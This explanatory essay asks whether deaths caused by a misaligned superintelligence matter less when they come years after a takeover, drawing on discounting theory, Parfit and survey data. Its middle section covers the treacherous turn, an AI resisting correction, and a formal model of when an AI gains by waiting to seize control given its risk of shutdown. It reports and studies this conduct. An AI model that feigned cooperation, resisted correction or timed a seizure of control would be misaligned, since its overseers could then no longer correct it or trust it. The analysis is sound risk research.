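# Should delayed harm from a misaligned superintelligence count as seriously as immediate harm?

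## What does it mean to say that an AI's harm is delayed?

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at practically every cognitive task. It is misaligned if its goals conflict with human interests. A misaligned superintelligence might kill or disempower people within days of gaining the power to do so, or only after years, decades or centuries. Many people would find the delayed case less alarming. Whether they should depends on what is delayed and why the delay would matter, and the phrase "delayed harm" doesn't specify either.

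Superintelligence is one step beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that it could be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice.

An AI can be misaligned without malice. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe a system that was meant to win a boat-racing video game but was rewarded for scoring points. It steered the boat in circles to collect points and never won the race. Another system learned to gather shields in a game with monsters, and kept gathering them in places that had no monsters. These failures hurt nobody, but the same kind of flaw is a worry in a far more powerful system. The economists Growiec and Prettner (2025)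 point out in *The Economics of p(doom)* that a powerful system pursuing almost any goal would probably use more and more energy, which people also need. This conflict can arise even if the machine is neither hostile nor conscious. The likelihood of any of this is disputed. Bales and colleagues report views ranging from extinction as the default outcome to doubt that the risk is significant at all.

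An AI takeover happens once AI makes the decisions that matter and humans can no longer overrule it. Growiec and Prettner use the term in a similar way. They allow that people might hand over their decisions willingly, because firms that keep slow humans in charge lose out to firms that don't. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, uses the word only for cases where AI systems actively seize power. The wider sense is more useful here because a long quiet period could follow either a willing handover or a seizure. Bales also distinguishes losing the capacity to build a decent daily life from what he calls disenfranchisement, the loss of human influence over where civilisation goes. People could be disenfranchised and still eat well and raise children.

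The last basic term is existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* collects definitions from the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, and both depend on the destruction of long-term potential. Extinction alone would be the wrong test because, as Greaves (2023) observes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will one day be unable to support life. The catastrophe must therefore lie in dying out too early. Greaves also counts cases in which people survive in permanently wretched conditions. Recovery is impossible in all these cases, and that needs its own argument. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that a powerful AI, even one that has escaped human control, is not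 yet an existential catastrophe, and that anyone who predicts one has to explain how humanity's options become permanently unavailable.

### Three intervals

Three stretches of time can each go by the name of "delay".

One delay runs from today until somebody builds the system. Forecasts of its length vary widely. Growiec and Prettner list expected dates between 2027 and 2047 for transformative AI, which could do every economically valuable task better than people. It might come some time before superintelligence. The 2047 date comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts. Rendall and colleagues note that many people now expect AGI within a decade.

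Another delay runs from when the system is built to the point of no return, the last moment at which people could still prevent the harm. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo imagines a superhuman system that its makers still keep confined. Nobody knows how to align it, rival groups will soon build and release their own, and there is no time left to persuade them of the danger. Years may pass before any AI runs the world, but the outcome is already settled. In two of his other examples the delay is negative, because the point of no return comes before anyone has built a superintelligence. Weaker AI systems might have become so profitable that no government will restrain them, or persuasion tools might have damaged public debate so badly that warnings no longer get through.

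The remaining interval runs from the point of no return to the deaths, or to the point when everyone can see that control has been lost. This delay matters most in what follows, where "delayed harm" means harm that occurs well after the act or event that made it unavoidable or likely.

Suppose that developers build a misaligned superintelligence in 2036, and that it later takes over and kills eight billion people. In scenario A it kills them in the week of the takeover, in scenario B 50 years later, and in scenario C 300 years after the takeover. In all three scenarios, the takeover is the point of no return. The build date and the delays are arbitrary.

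| | System built | Point of no return | Deaths | Years from no return to deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario A | 2036 | 2041 | 2041 | 0 |
| Scenario B | 2036 | 2041 | 2091 | 50 |
| Scenario C | 2036 | 2041 | 2341 | 300 |

The three histories are identical until 2041. People have exactly as long to prevent the deaths in B as those in A, even though the two sets of deaths occur fifty years apart.

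The example assumes that the population stays at roughly today's eight billion and that every case ends in extinction. The steady population is a simplification, since a real one would grow or shrink over 300 years, perhaps enormously. The example also sets aside the lives that people lead in the meantime. Fifty more years of human life, if those years are good, make B a better history than A on the whole, but that benefit gives no reason to think that the killing in 2091 is a smaller harm than the killing in 2041.

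Real events might not have such clear dates. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) contrasts abrupt takeover with a slow process in which AI replaces human labour and thinking across the economy, culture and the state, and people lose influence through many small steps. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) also concedes that there may be no specific moment when anyone "launches" a superintelligence, and he models a single launch only because it makes the structure of the problem easier to see. The point of no return also depends on what someone is able to do. A government that could shut down every large data centre would reach it later than a campaigner who could only write letters. The year 2041 in the table therefore stands for what may be a gradual loss of influence, and it makes more sense to ask how much people could still change in any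 given year.

Whether a harm is delayed also depends on what counts as the harm. Greaves describes a case called "Secret lock-in", in which a dictatorship takes over the world and most people hope to overthrow it, not knowing that powerful AI has made it permanent. Intuitively, she says, the existential catastrophe happens when the dictatorship takes over, and people who later discovered that it was permanent would only be learning what had already happened. Her rulers are human, but the same reasoning applies to a misaligned AI. In scenarios B and C, humanity's prospects collapse in 2041, while everyone is still alive. By this reasoning, the catastrophe happens then, and only the deaths are delayed.

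### Five meanings of "it is later, so it matters less"

Someone who thinks scenario C less serious than scenario A could have any of five things in mind.

1. The date itself reduces the harm. A death in 2341 is less bad than an otherwise identical death in 2041, only because it comes later. Economists call this pure time preference, here written δ.
2. People will be richer by then. An extra unit of goods does less for a rich person than for a poor one, so later goods and money get less weight. This is a large part of consumption discounting.
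3. The harm is less likely to happen. Forecasts about distant years are often shakier, and something else might have ended humanity first. The chance per year of such an ending, given that it has not happened yet, is a hazard rate.
4. The victims are different people. On ordinary lifespans, nobody who is alive at the takeover in scenario C is alive when the killing starts.
5. There is more time to prevent it.

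The philosopher Parfit's 1983 essay *Energy Policy and the Further Future* gives the classic argument against combining these five reasons into one general discount on the future. Parfit held that a mere difference in timing is "in itself morally neutral". Remoteness in time correlates only roughly with facts that matter morally, such as greater wealth or lower probability. A policy that discounts for time will therefore go wrong where that correlation fails, so Parfit concluded that each reason needs judging on its merits.

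Later harms usually fall on richer people and are less certain to happen, but neither may be true with a misaligned superintelligence. Economic growth has made most generations richer than their grandparents, but the people of scenario B spend fifty years under a system whose goals conflict with theirs, and they might be rich or destitute. Predictions about the distant future are usually less certain, but if the takeover is irreversible and the system's plans lead to human deaths, the deaths of 2091 may be close to certain from 2041 onwards.

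The five claims also need different kinds of answer. No measurement could show whether the date itself matters, since two people could agree on every fact about 2341 and still disagree about that. Whether people will be richer is a forecast, and whether wealth affects how bad it is to be killed is a separate question. Judging whether later harm is less likely requires evidence about AI, other dangers and what people might invent in the meantime.

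People disagree about which victims' interests count. Bostrom distinguishes a person-affecting perspective, which in his paper covers the interests of people who already exist, from an impersonal one that includes everyone who might come to exist. He puts the average remaining life expectancy of people alive today at 40 years. If so, many of those alive at the takeover in scenario B would die of ordinary causes before the killing, and from the person-affecting perspective their deaths would not count as part of the harm. Someone who counts all victims alike, whenever they are born, would see no difference between A and C in this respect.

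A delay gives people more time to prevent the harm only if it comes before the point of no return. An extra fifty years before that point would be very valuable, but the fifty years in scenario B come after it, when by definition nobody can prevent the harm.

### Expected value and the discount rate

The debate often uses expected value, which is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A 10% chance that eight billion people die and a 90% chance that nobody does comes to 800 million expected deaths. Someone who thinks the end of humanity is worse than the deaths of its last members has to give extinction a larger figure than the number of deaths.

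A discount rate is the yearly percentage by which a future cost or benefit gets less weight than a present one. In its most common form the weight of something that happens t years from now is

weight = e^(-rt)

where r is the rate, as a decimal, and e is the constant 2.718. At a rate of 3%, something ten years away has a weight of e^(-0.3), or about 0.74. An accident that injures 100 people in ten years' time then counts the same as one that injures 74 people today. If the chance of the accident is only 10%, the discounted expected harm is 0.1 × 100 × 0.74, or 7.4 injuries. Because the weight shrinks by the same proportion every year, it halves about every 23 years at this rate, and over decades and centuries the effect on a death toll becomes very large.

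The length of the delay depends on the starting date. Growiec and Prettner set t = 0 at the takeover, whereas someone deciding today would count from today, which in the example puts the deaths 15, 65 and 315 years away. With a constant rate, the starting date doesn't affect how the scenarios compare. The weight of A divided by the weight of B is then e^(50r), because the ratio depends only on the fifty-year gap between them.

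The formula doesn't show why r has a particular value, which is how the five meanings get mixed up in practice. Growiec and Prettner multiply the welfare of each future year by two factors. One is e^(-ρt), where ρ (rho) is their discount rate. The other, M(t), is the probability that humanity is still alive in year t. If the yearly risk of extinction is a constant m, then M(t) is e^(-mt), and the product of the two factors is e^(-(ρ+m)t). A planner who cares 1% less about each later year and sees no risk of extinction therefore uses the same weights as one who cares about all years equally and sees a 1% yearly risk, even though the first has taken a moral position and the second has made a forecast. Growiec and Prettner say that even ρ alone can reflect several things, including short-sightedness, fear of one's own death or of human extinction, and views about fairness between generations.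 Extinction could then be counted twice, once in ρ and once in M(t). Bostrom avoids the equivalent mistake with individual deaths by modelling mortality separately and using his discount rate only for pure time preference.

### Gravity, probability and urgency

In the accident example, the 100 injuries measure the gravity of the harm, meaning how bad it is if it happens, and the 10% is its probability. Parfit shows how easily people confuse the two. Suppose that radiation might escape from a store of nuclear waste in 400 years. Somebody may well have invented a remedy by then, which is a good reason to worry less about the escape, because it makes deaths less likely. But Parfit finds it indefensible to claim that deaths which do occur in 400 years matter less.

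The calculation leaves out urgency, or how soon people must act. Urgency depends on the point of no return, and the date of the deaths is a poor guide to that. Kokotajlo quotes Ord's advice to focus on "the time of action", when people can still do something, rather than the time of the event. Ord's example was climate change, where the effects may arrive long after the chance to avert them has gone. The same can be true of AI risks. Suppose the dates were changed so that scenario C had its point of no return in 2030 and its deaths in 2330, while scenario A had both in 2060. The deaths in A would come 270 years before those in C, but people would have to deal with C first. Anyone who took the two in order of their death dates would start with A and could easily miss the only chance to prevent C.

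## How could a misaligned superintelligence do its worst harm years after it is built?

In Scenarios B and C, a misaligned AI takes over in 2041 and then leaves people alive for another 50 or 300 years. It isn't obvious why any system would do that. In a well-known thought experiment, a machine whose goal is to make paperclips turns first the Earth and then much of the universe into paperclips. Growiec and Prettner class it as a system that doesn't care about people at all, and in their model everyone dies as soon as such a system takes over. But they and others also describe ways the worst harm could come much later, either because the system waits on purpose or because of a delay that nobody plans.

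### Waiting on purpose

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes a "treacherous turn." An AI cooperates with people while it is weak, and cooperates better as it becomes more capable. Once it is strong enough that nobody can stop it, it starts to pursue its own goals. In Bostrom's story, accidents with driverless trucks and military drones become rarer as the software improves, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer.

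A misaligned system's goals don't need to change for it to turn harmful years later, because its incentives change as it grows stronger. As the Alignment Forum's *Treacherous Turn* explains, a weak agent does better by trading with others than by fighting them, and it has a reason to seem friendly while its operators can still shut it down or alter its goals. A strong enough agent can take what it wants and resist its operators. The system doesn't have to value its own survival either. Bostrom points out that an AI might not mind being switched off if it expects its programmers to build a successor with similar goals.

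In *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that a wait of decades might matter little to a machine with no natural lifespan. In the meantime, people would come to trust it and hand over more of their infrastructure, finance, healthcare and government. By the time it did anything hostile, they would have little ability left to resist.

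In the simplest version of the treacherous turn, the point of no return comes shortly before the system strikes. Until then, people could still stop it if they knew what it wanted. In Yampolskiy's version, they gradually lose that ability while the system waits. A country that runs its power grid, hospitals and food deliveries on one system may be unable to switch it off without killing many of its own citizens, and the country could reach that point years before anyone has a reason to try.

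### When waiting pays

An AI that can run indefinitely may still care only about the near term. If it cares only about this year's profit, it has no reason to pursue a plan that takes thirty years to work. *Scheming AIs* (2023) distinguishes how long a system can last from how far ahead it cares, and adds that even a system with a limited time horizon can have a reason to wait, as long as the opportunity comes soon enough for it to care about. In one of its examples, a model at a second-tier AI company expects a general AI uprising within a few years. Such a model might have a reason to wait until then, although that would also depend on how much power its own values would get afterwards.

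A system that cannot die of old age can still lose everything it is working for if its developers retrain or replace it. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) combines this risk with the system's patience. In each period of the model, an AI under human control earns a fixed reward and faces a fixed chance p that people shut it down for good. It values each period's reward at γ (gamma) times the previous period's. The AI can also seize control at a one-off loss C, which always succeeds and prevents anyone from shutting it down afterwards.

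Suppose a period is a year, the yearly reward is 1, γ is 0.99 and p is 1%. Staying under human control is then worth 1/(1 - 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50. Seizing control is worth 99 minus C, so it is the better option for the system if C is less than about 49. The shutdown risk has the same effect as extra impatience, because the system discounts each additional year by a factor of γ × (1 - p) instead of γ.

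In Saklakov's model, the AI either seizes power immediately or never does, because the reward, the risk and what it loses by trying are the same every year. A treacherous turn, in which an AI cooperates until it is ready to seize power, therefore requires the AI's prospects to improve with time.

A small extension shows how fast they have to improve. Let P(t) be the chance that a takeover succeeds if the system attempts it in year t. Success is worth V to the system, and failure is worth nothing. Then

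value of acting in year t = V × P(t) × e^(-(r + h)t)

where r is the system's own discount rate and h is the hazard rate of replacement or retraining. Waiting a little longer raises this value only while

P'(t)/P(t) > r + h

where P'(t) is the rate at which P(t) is rising. In words, the system gains by waiting only while its chance of success grows proportionally faster than its discount rate plus its yearly risk of replacement or retraining.

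Suppose a system has a 40% chance of succeeding if it acts today and a 60% chance if it acts in five years. Its chance of success grows by about 8% a year in proportional terms. If its discount rate is 1% and its yearly risk of replacement is 3%, these add up to only 4% a year, less than the 8% growth, so it should wait. Acting in five years is worth 0.6 × e^(-0.2), or 0.49 of the value of certain success today, compared with 0.40 for acting now.

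If developers replace their systems more often, and the yearly risk is 10%, the total rises to 11%. Acting in five years is then worth only 0.6 × e^(-0.55), or 0.35 of the prize, so this system does better to act now.

Frequent replacement gives a misaligned system a reason to hurry. A system that hurries succeeds 40% of the time, while a patient one has an 86% chance of lasting five years and then a 60% chance of success, or 52% overall. On these numbers, the patient system is more dangerous, ignoring what any replacement might do.

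The condition also limits how long waiting can be worthwhile. A probability cannot exceed 100%, so a system that starts with a 40% chance of success can at most multiply its chances by 2.5. If its discount rate and replacement risk add up to 4% a year, waiting more than about 23 years is worse than acting today, even if success is certain by then. The limit is under three years for a system that starts at 90% and about 115 years for one that starts at 1%. A wait of several decades therefore makes sense for a system that starts with poor odds, or one that is both very patient and very secure.

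If Yampolskiy is right, the system would have some of that security, since people who depend on a system will be reluctant to replace it. Given Bostrom's point about successors, the system would also lose little if its replacement had the same goals. The calculation also leaves out whatever the system gets while it waits. If people are already giving it much of what it wants, it has more to lose from a failed attempt and can wait longer.

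### Goals that turn lethal later

A system can delay its takeover out of strategic patience, but this cannot explain why the people in scenario B live for another fifty years after it, because the system no longer needs to wait once it has taken over. More plausibly, the system has no reason to kill them in 2041 and acquires one later.

An AI can become harmful without any change in its goal, because its options change. In Bostrom's example, an AI's goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first it can only do this by being useful, so it answers questions well and earns money. Later it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) mentions an AI that exists only to maximise a company's revenue. It might serve the company well for some time before it can raise revenue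 in ways that plainly harm society.

Growiec and Prettner model this idea with two kinds of goods that people need, C1 and C2. The system's goal includes only C1. C2 might be fresh water, oxygen, certain nutrients or a survivable air temperature. At first, it may be impossible to produce C1 without also providing C2, in which case people get both. Once the system invents a way to produce C1 without C2, it cuts C2 to the minimum, because C2 uses resources and contributes nothing to its goal. In the model, the probability that humanity survives is 1 until that invention and 0 from then on. If the invention comes fifty years after the takeover, the result is scenario B.

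The opposite mistake is a goal that includes too much. A system might value some good that nobody has invented yet and that turns out to be lethal, so the harm would again begin only after the invention. Growiec and Prettner give two examples: bacteria that help produce energy but kill people, and a blissful, addictive drug unknown when the system's values became fixed.

Grace doubts that such gaps in a goal are a natural error for modern AI. A child who draws a face from memory may leave out the nose, but an AI that has learned from many pictures of faces almost never does. In the same way, someone who lists human values might forget one, while a system that learns values from many examples might come very close to all of them. This is a good reply to the crudest version of the worry, in which engineers forget to mention oxygen. It works less well for inventions that don't exist yet, because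 the examples come from a world in which food and breathable air go together. They may be a poor guide to what the system will value once it can have one without the other.

Grace also questions how single-minded AI systems will be. A system could plan and forecast like someone trying to make Walmart profitable, without searching all possible actions for the one that raises profit most. Customers might prefer such a system, because strict maximisers would keep surprising them. It would also be much less likely than a strict maximiser to remove the oxygen once it could.

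One reason to expect this delay to be fairly short is that C2 uses up some of the system's resources, so the system has an incentive to invent the separating technology as soon as it can. The delay would last centuries only if the technology were difficult to invent even for a superintelligence.

### Systems that start out aligned

A superintelligence might share human goals on the day it takes over and still cause a disaster later. Growiec and Prettner give two reasons. People may discover that what they asked for was a mistake, as they have often revised their ideas of a good life. The system may also rewrite itself or build a successor, and its goals may shift in the process.

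Either problem would be manageable if the system were corrigible, meaning that people could still correct its goals after deployment. But a system that judges every proposal by its current goals will usually judge a change to those goals to be bad, and so resist it. Growiec and Prettner cite a 2024 experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues as evidence of such resistance in Anthropic's language model Claude. They also imagine a system that damages the climate by driving rapid economic growth, and continues after people have seen the danger and want to change course.

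Their formula for the probability of doom, by which they mean extinction or permanent disempowerment, has a separate term for this path:

p(doom) = p1 × p2 × p3 + p1 × p2 × (1 - p3) × p4

Here p1 is the probability that transformative AI arrives, p2 that it then takes over, p3 that it is misaligned from the start and p4 that it is non-corrigible. If each is set at 0.5 for illustration, the first term is 12.5% and the second is 6.25%, so a third of the danger would come from systems that were aligned when they took over. The formula treats every non-corrigible system as eventually disastrous. That is a strong assumption, since some fixed goals might remain good enough.

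Disaster could also arrive through side effects that nobody wants, including the AI. In another of Growiec and Prettner's scenarios, the chance per year of human extinction rises as the economy grows. Economic growth might make a nuclear war or a bioweapon more likely, let pollutants build up, or leave people without purpose or social ties in a world they no longer run. In one version of the model, with consumption at the takeover set to 1, the hazard rate after t years is

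m(t) = ε × g × t

where g is the growth rate of consumption and ε (epsilon) measures how strongly consumption raises the danger.

If g is 30% and ε is arbitrarily set at 0.001, the annual chance of extinction is 0.3% after ten years and 3% after a hundred.

| Years after the takeover | Yearly extinction hazard | Chance that humanity is still alive |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3% | 98.5% |
| 50 | 1.5% | 69% |
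| 100 | 3% | 22% |

Humanity's expected lifespan is the square root of π/(2εg), or about 72 years here. If growth were 5% a year, it would be 177 years. Growiec and Prettner also consider a hazard that levels off at a maximum.

If people were in charge, they might reduce this danger as it grew. Growiec and Prettner draw on earlier models by Aschenbrenner and Trammell in which a richer society notices the rising risk and spends more on safety. An AI whose values became fixed before anyone noticed the risk might not do the same. Growiec and Prettner argue that even a superintelligence that valued human welfare could fail to foresee extinction, because it could predict only some of the consequences of its actions, especially when those actions transform the whole environment. That makes the scenario possible, though it seems less likely the more capable the system is.

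Finally, the system might stop operating. It could alter itself to receive unlimited reward for doing nothing, or it could switch itself off because it expects a future that is bad by its own standards. People would be left with factories and computers they could not run or repair, and might have to rebuild from a primitive level of technology amid violent conflict. Growiec and Prettner leave open whether this would be an existential catastrophe. A longer delay would make this harm worse, because many people would still remember how to run a power station five years after the takeover, but nobody would after a hundred.

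### Losing influence slowly

People might lose control of their future even if every AI did what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues first ask why economies, states and cultures serve human interests as well as they do. They think voting and consumer choice are part of the reason, but the need for human work is a larger part. Labour receives about 60% of American GDP, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of it, so firms have to satisfy people who earn and spend. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Even harmful ideologies have had to keep enough followers alive to spread them.

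If AI does the work, these institutions can carry on without people. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its voters, as is already the case for some governments with large oil revenues. The problem can also spread between institutions, since companies can use their profits to influence laws and public opinion. If the state supports everyone who has lost a job, people come to rely on it at the same time as it stops needing them.

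Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever while their share of wealth and decisions shrinks towards zero. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy or because markets no longer supply what they need. A society could spend a long time in relative disempowerment before absolute disempowerment began. If people had lost the power to change course by then, they would have lived comfortably for years between the point of no return and the deaths, as in scenarios B and C.

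In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative risks. A decisive risk is an abrupt, large-scale event that would cause extinction or an unrecoverable decline. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller disruptions that weaken society until some trigger causes an unrecoverable collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this process to climate change, where each emission seems minor but the total can do irreversible damage.

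Kasirzadeh's illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fake images and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, networks of hacked household devices attack power grids, and surveillance has spread through democracies as well as dictatorships. Each of these problems makes the others harder to deal with. The collapse in this scenario happens without a superintelligence.

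Accumulative harm differs from delayed harm. Growiec and Prettner classify the goal that omits oxygen as a decisive risk, although the deaths could come long after the takeover, and they count only the mounting side effects as accumulative. In Kasirzadeh's story, people are already suffering years before the collapse. Only the worst harm comes late, and the earlier damage gives some warning of it.

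Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, argues that both accounts leave out society's response. The feedback in them only makes things worse, and opposition, conflict and changes of course hardly appear. Jedlička argues that people act on how they interpret a technology, so the expectation of powerful AI could set off political movements and upheavals before the technology arrives. A slow decline would give people more time to act than a sudden takeover would.

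The objection is reasonable, but it overlooks part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument. They ask why people wouldn't notice and coordinate, and answer that resistance depends on the same powers that AI erodes. A general strike is a serious threat only while the economy needs workers, and a government with automated police and soldiers has less to fear from a revolt. Opposition is therefore most likely to succeed early, when the damage is still small and the case for drastic action is hardest to make. Jedlička's point suggests that a steady loss of human power is less likely, but it doesn't show that the outcome will be good, since he also expects that conflict could push events in sudden new directions.

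### Would trade serve an AI better?

Several of these routes assume that a powerful misaligned system would eventually take what people have. The economist Henry Thompson disputes that in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Thompson considers an AI that gives human welfare no weight and needs zinc, which people own, to make paperclips. If the owners can punish theft severely enough, the AI does better to buy the zinc.

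Thompson then removes people's advantages one at a time. If they cannot punish the AI but can move to a rival system's territory, an AI that takes too much will lose its source of income. If there is only one AI and nowhere to go, a patient system will still take only part of what people produce each year, because taking everything would leave little to take later. If the AI has no long-term stake in humanity, people can refuse to produce more than they need to survive. The AI cannot steal goods that don't exist yet, so it may have to pay for them in advance. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires a short-sighted AI and people who can neither punish it nor leave.

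Patience has the opposite effect in Saklakov's model, where a far-sighted AI has more reason to seize control. If γ falls from 0.99 to 0.9 and p stays at 1%, the system does better not to seize control, even if it would lose only a year's reward by doing so, because that loss outweighs the benefit of removing a small risk to later rewards. The two models differ on whether the AI needs people. Saklakov's system earns as much after the takeover as before it, whereas Thompson's depends partly on what people produce.

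Thompson's reply is therefore strongest while human work is valuable to the AI. Growiec and Prettner assume in their takeover scenarios that machines can do all of that work. Threatening to stop working would then give people no leverage, and the land and energy they use would be worth more to the AI than their output.

Suppose an AI gains 10 units of value a year from trading with people, and would gain 6 units a year from using the resources they live on itself. Leaving aside any losses from seizing the resources, it should trade. But if better technology raises the value of using the resources by 1% a year while the gains from trade stay the same, seizure becomes the better choice after about 51 years. With growth of 10% a year, this happens after a little over five years. Until then, the AI would have good reason to keep every bargain, but people would be safe only while trade was worth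 more to it than seizure.

A misaligned superintelligence would still have some reasons not to harm people once their labour was no longer valuable. People who pose no threat may not be worth fighting. If many AI systems own property, each may also want rules against theft, and those rules could protect human owners too. If one system robbed people, the others would have reason to fear being robbed next. The rules would protect people less if the AI systems could agree to exempt humans and trust one another to make no further exceptions.

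## Is a harm less bad because it happens later?

A misaligned AI kills eight billion people in 2041 in scenario A, and eight billion in 2341 in scenario C. To see whether the date alone matters, suppose that both sets of deaths are certain, the victims are equally rich, and each loses the same number of good years. Anyone who still thinks the deaths in 2341 are less bad has a pure time preference, which means a δ above zero.

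Most philosophers who have written about δ think it should be zero. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* that, from an impartial point of view, when people live cannot affect the value of their happiness. He allowed only that effects on later people are less certain. In 1928 the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey calculated how much of its income a nation should save, without giving later enjoyments less weight. He called discounting them "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, defends a form of discounting but lists more than twenty authors who reject it.

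Some philosophers who reject pure time preference are not utilitarians. Mogensen (2019), in *‘The only ethical argument for positive δ’?*, points out that John Rawls, probably the most prominent critic of utilitarianism in the last century, saw no grounds for it. Simon Caney, another critic of utilitarianism, argues that being born in 2300 rather than 2000 doesn't make a person less deserving or their needs less pressing, so it is the wrong kind of fact to reduce what others owe them.

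Pure time preference also gives different weights to the deaths of people who are alive at the same time. If δ is positive, the death of a man who dies in 2041 at 50 counts for more than the death of a girl born that year who dies in 2091, also at 50, although both are alive in 2041. Crooked Timber's *“Future generations” are already here* (2012) makes this objection and adds that generations overlap, so no date divides present people from future ones. Many children alive in 2012 will still be alive in 2100.

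### Broken glass

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit describes someone who leaves broken glass in the undergrowth of a wood. A hundred years later, the glass cuts a child. The child would have been unharmed if the person had buried the glass safely, so the act harmed the child, even though the child didn't exist when the glass was left there. If a child had been cut the next morning instead, the injury would have hurt no more and the carelessness would have been no worse.

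This harm is delayed, but anyone could have picked up the glass during those hundred years. In scenario C, nobody can prevent the deaths after 2041.

In a 1992 essay with the economist Tyler Cowen, Parfit reversed the example by making the reader the later victim, who learns at 21 that they will soon die of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted more dessert. With a δ of 1% a year over 2,000 years, one death in her time would count as much as about 439 million deaths now. Few people alive today would accept that their deaths matter so little.

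Parfit argued against the social discount rate, a single yearly rate that a government applies to all future costs and benefits. He did so first in *An Attack on the Social Discount Rate* (1981) and then at greater length in the 1983 essay, where he answered six arguments for the rate. Most of these arguments rely on a factor that only roughly correlates with how late an effect comes, and he usually replies that we should count that factor directly.

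The argument from probability is that predictions about distant years are less reliable. Parfit accepts that people should worry less about unlikely deaths, but a fixed yearly discount rate is a poor measure of how unlikely they are. At 5% a year, he writes, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 400 years. (The correct figure is about 300 million.) Someone who uses that rate to account for uncertainty would have to believe that the later deaths are hundreds of millions of times less likely. Some predictions even become more likely to be true with time. For example, a particular dam is more likely to have burst by 2341 than by 2041.

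The argument from opportunity costs relies on people being able to invest money they receive early. If a government earns 5% a year, it can pay somebody a million dollars in twenty years by setting aside about $377,000 today. Parfit replies that many benefits cannot be invested. If a new airport destroys a stretch of beautiful countryside, people lose the enjoyment of it every year, and they could not have invested that enjoyment. He also considers a policy that might cause genetic deformities. Compensation for a deformity in twenty years costs less today than compensation for one next year. This is a reason to worry less about the later deformity, but only if somebody will actually pay the compensation. Nobody could compensate the victims of an extinction, so this reason does not apply in any of the three scenarios.

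People also discount the future because their successors will probably be richer. Parfit considers this a good reason to give less weight to a rich person's extra income, whenever that person lives. It is no reason to discount the losses of successors who turn out to be poor, and it doesn't apply when wealth is equal, as it is here.

The argument from democracy is that a government should discount the future if its voters do. Parfit distinguishes whether a community is justified in caring less about later people from whether its government should overrule it if it is not justified. Democratic principles help answer only the second question. If most voters wanted to start an aggressive war and cared nothing for the foreigners it would kill, that would not justify their indifference.

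### What people say about later lives

Voters may not discount later lives as heavily as this argument assumes. In *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994) surveyed about 3,000 American households by telephone in 1990 and 1991. They asked people to choose between two pollution-control programmes that cost the same. In one version, Program A would save 100 lives now and Program B would save 200 lives in 25 years. The interviewers then changed the terms and asked again, which gave a range for how many lives saved later each person considered equal to one saved now. The length of the delay varied between groups.

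For the median respondent, saving one life today was as good as saving 2.3 lives in five years, 6 lives in 25 years or 45 lives in 100 years. The implied discount rate fell from about 17% a year over five years to under 4% a year over 100 years. Of those asked about a 100-year delay, 47% preferred saving 100 people now to saving 7,000 in 100 years. But about one person in ten preferred a programme that saved lives later, even when it saved fewer.

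These answers support pure time preference less strongly than they appear to, because many of the reasons people gave had nothing to do with it. Cropper and colleagues asked some of those who always chose the present programme to explain why. In their Washington survey, 31% of this group said that technological progress would provide ways to save people in the future, and 15% said that the future is uncertain. Another 32% said that one should live day by day, which comes closest to preferring the present for its own sake.

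A commenter on the forum post *older people may place less moral value on the far future* removes the uncertainty by imagining a time traveller who can save one life in either 1800 or 1900. The traveller can be confident of success in both years and has no obvious reason to prefer the earlier one.

In a survey of 401 people published in 2003, the psychologist Shane Frederick tested how much the wording of such questions changes the answers. Lloyd reports several of his results, shown here beside the earlier finding.

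| Survey | What people had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cropper and colleagues | Choose between lives saved now and lives saved in 100 years | Median: one life now equals 45 later |
| Frederick | Name the number of lives saved in 100 years that would match 100 saved this year | Median: 324, or about 3 later lives for each one now |
| Frederick | Compare one death next year with one death in 100 years, both from pollution | 64% called them equally bad |
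| Frederick | Choose between saving 300 lives in this generation and saving 100 in each of three generations | 80% chose to spread them out |
| Frederick | Choose between 55 lives now plus 105 in 25 years, and 100 now plus 50 in 25 years | 54% chose the second, which saves ten fewer |

The exchange rate was about fourteen times smaller in the survey that asked people to name a number than in the one that asked them to choose a programme, although the surveys also differed in other ways. *How to measure time preferences* describes the same pattern within Frederick's own study, which compared seven ways of asking. He suspected that offering people a choice between some lives now and more lives later gives them the idea that later lives should count for less.

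Lloyd thinks Frederick's study, on balance, supports the view that people discount, though he would not draw a firm conclusion from one study. The 80% may have wanted fairness between generations, and the 54% chose an option that was both less equal and less effective. Lloyd also notes that the question about pollution deaths is about how bad the deaths are, not how strongly anyone must prevent them. It is therefore the most direct evidence on whether people think a later harm is less bad, and most respondents thought it was not.

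### Saving for an endless future

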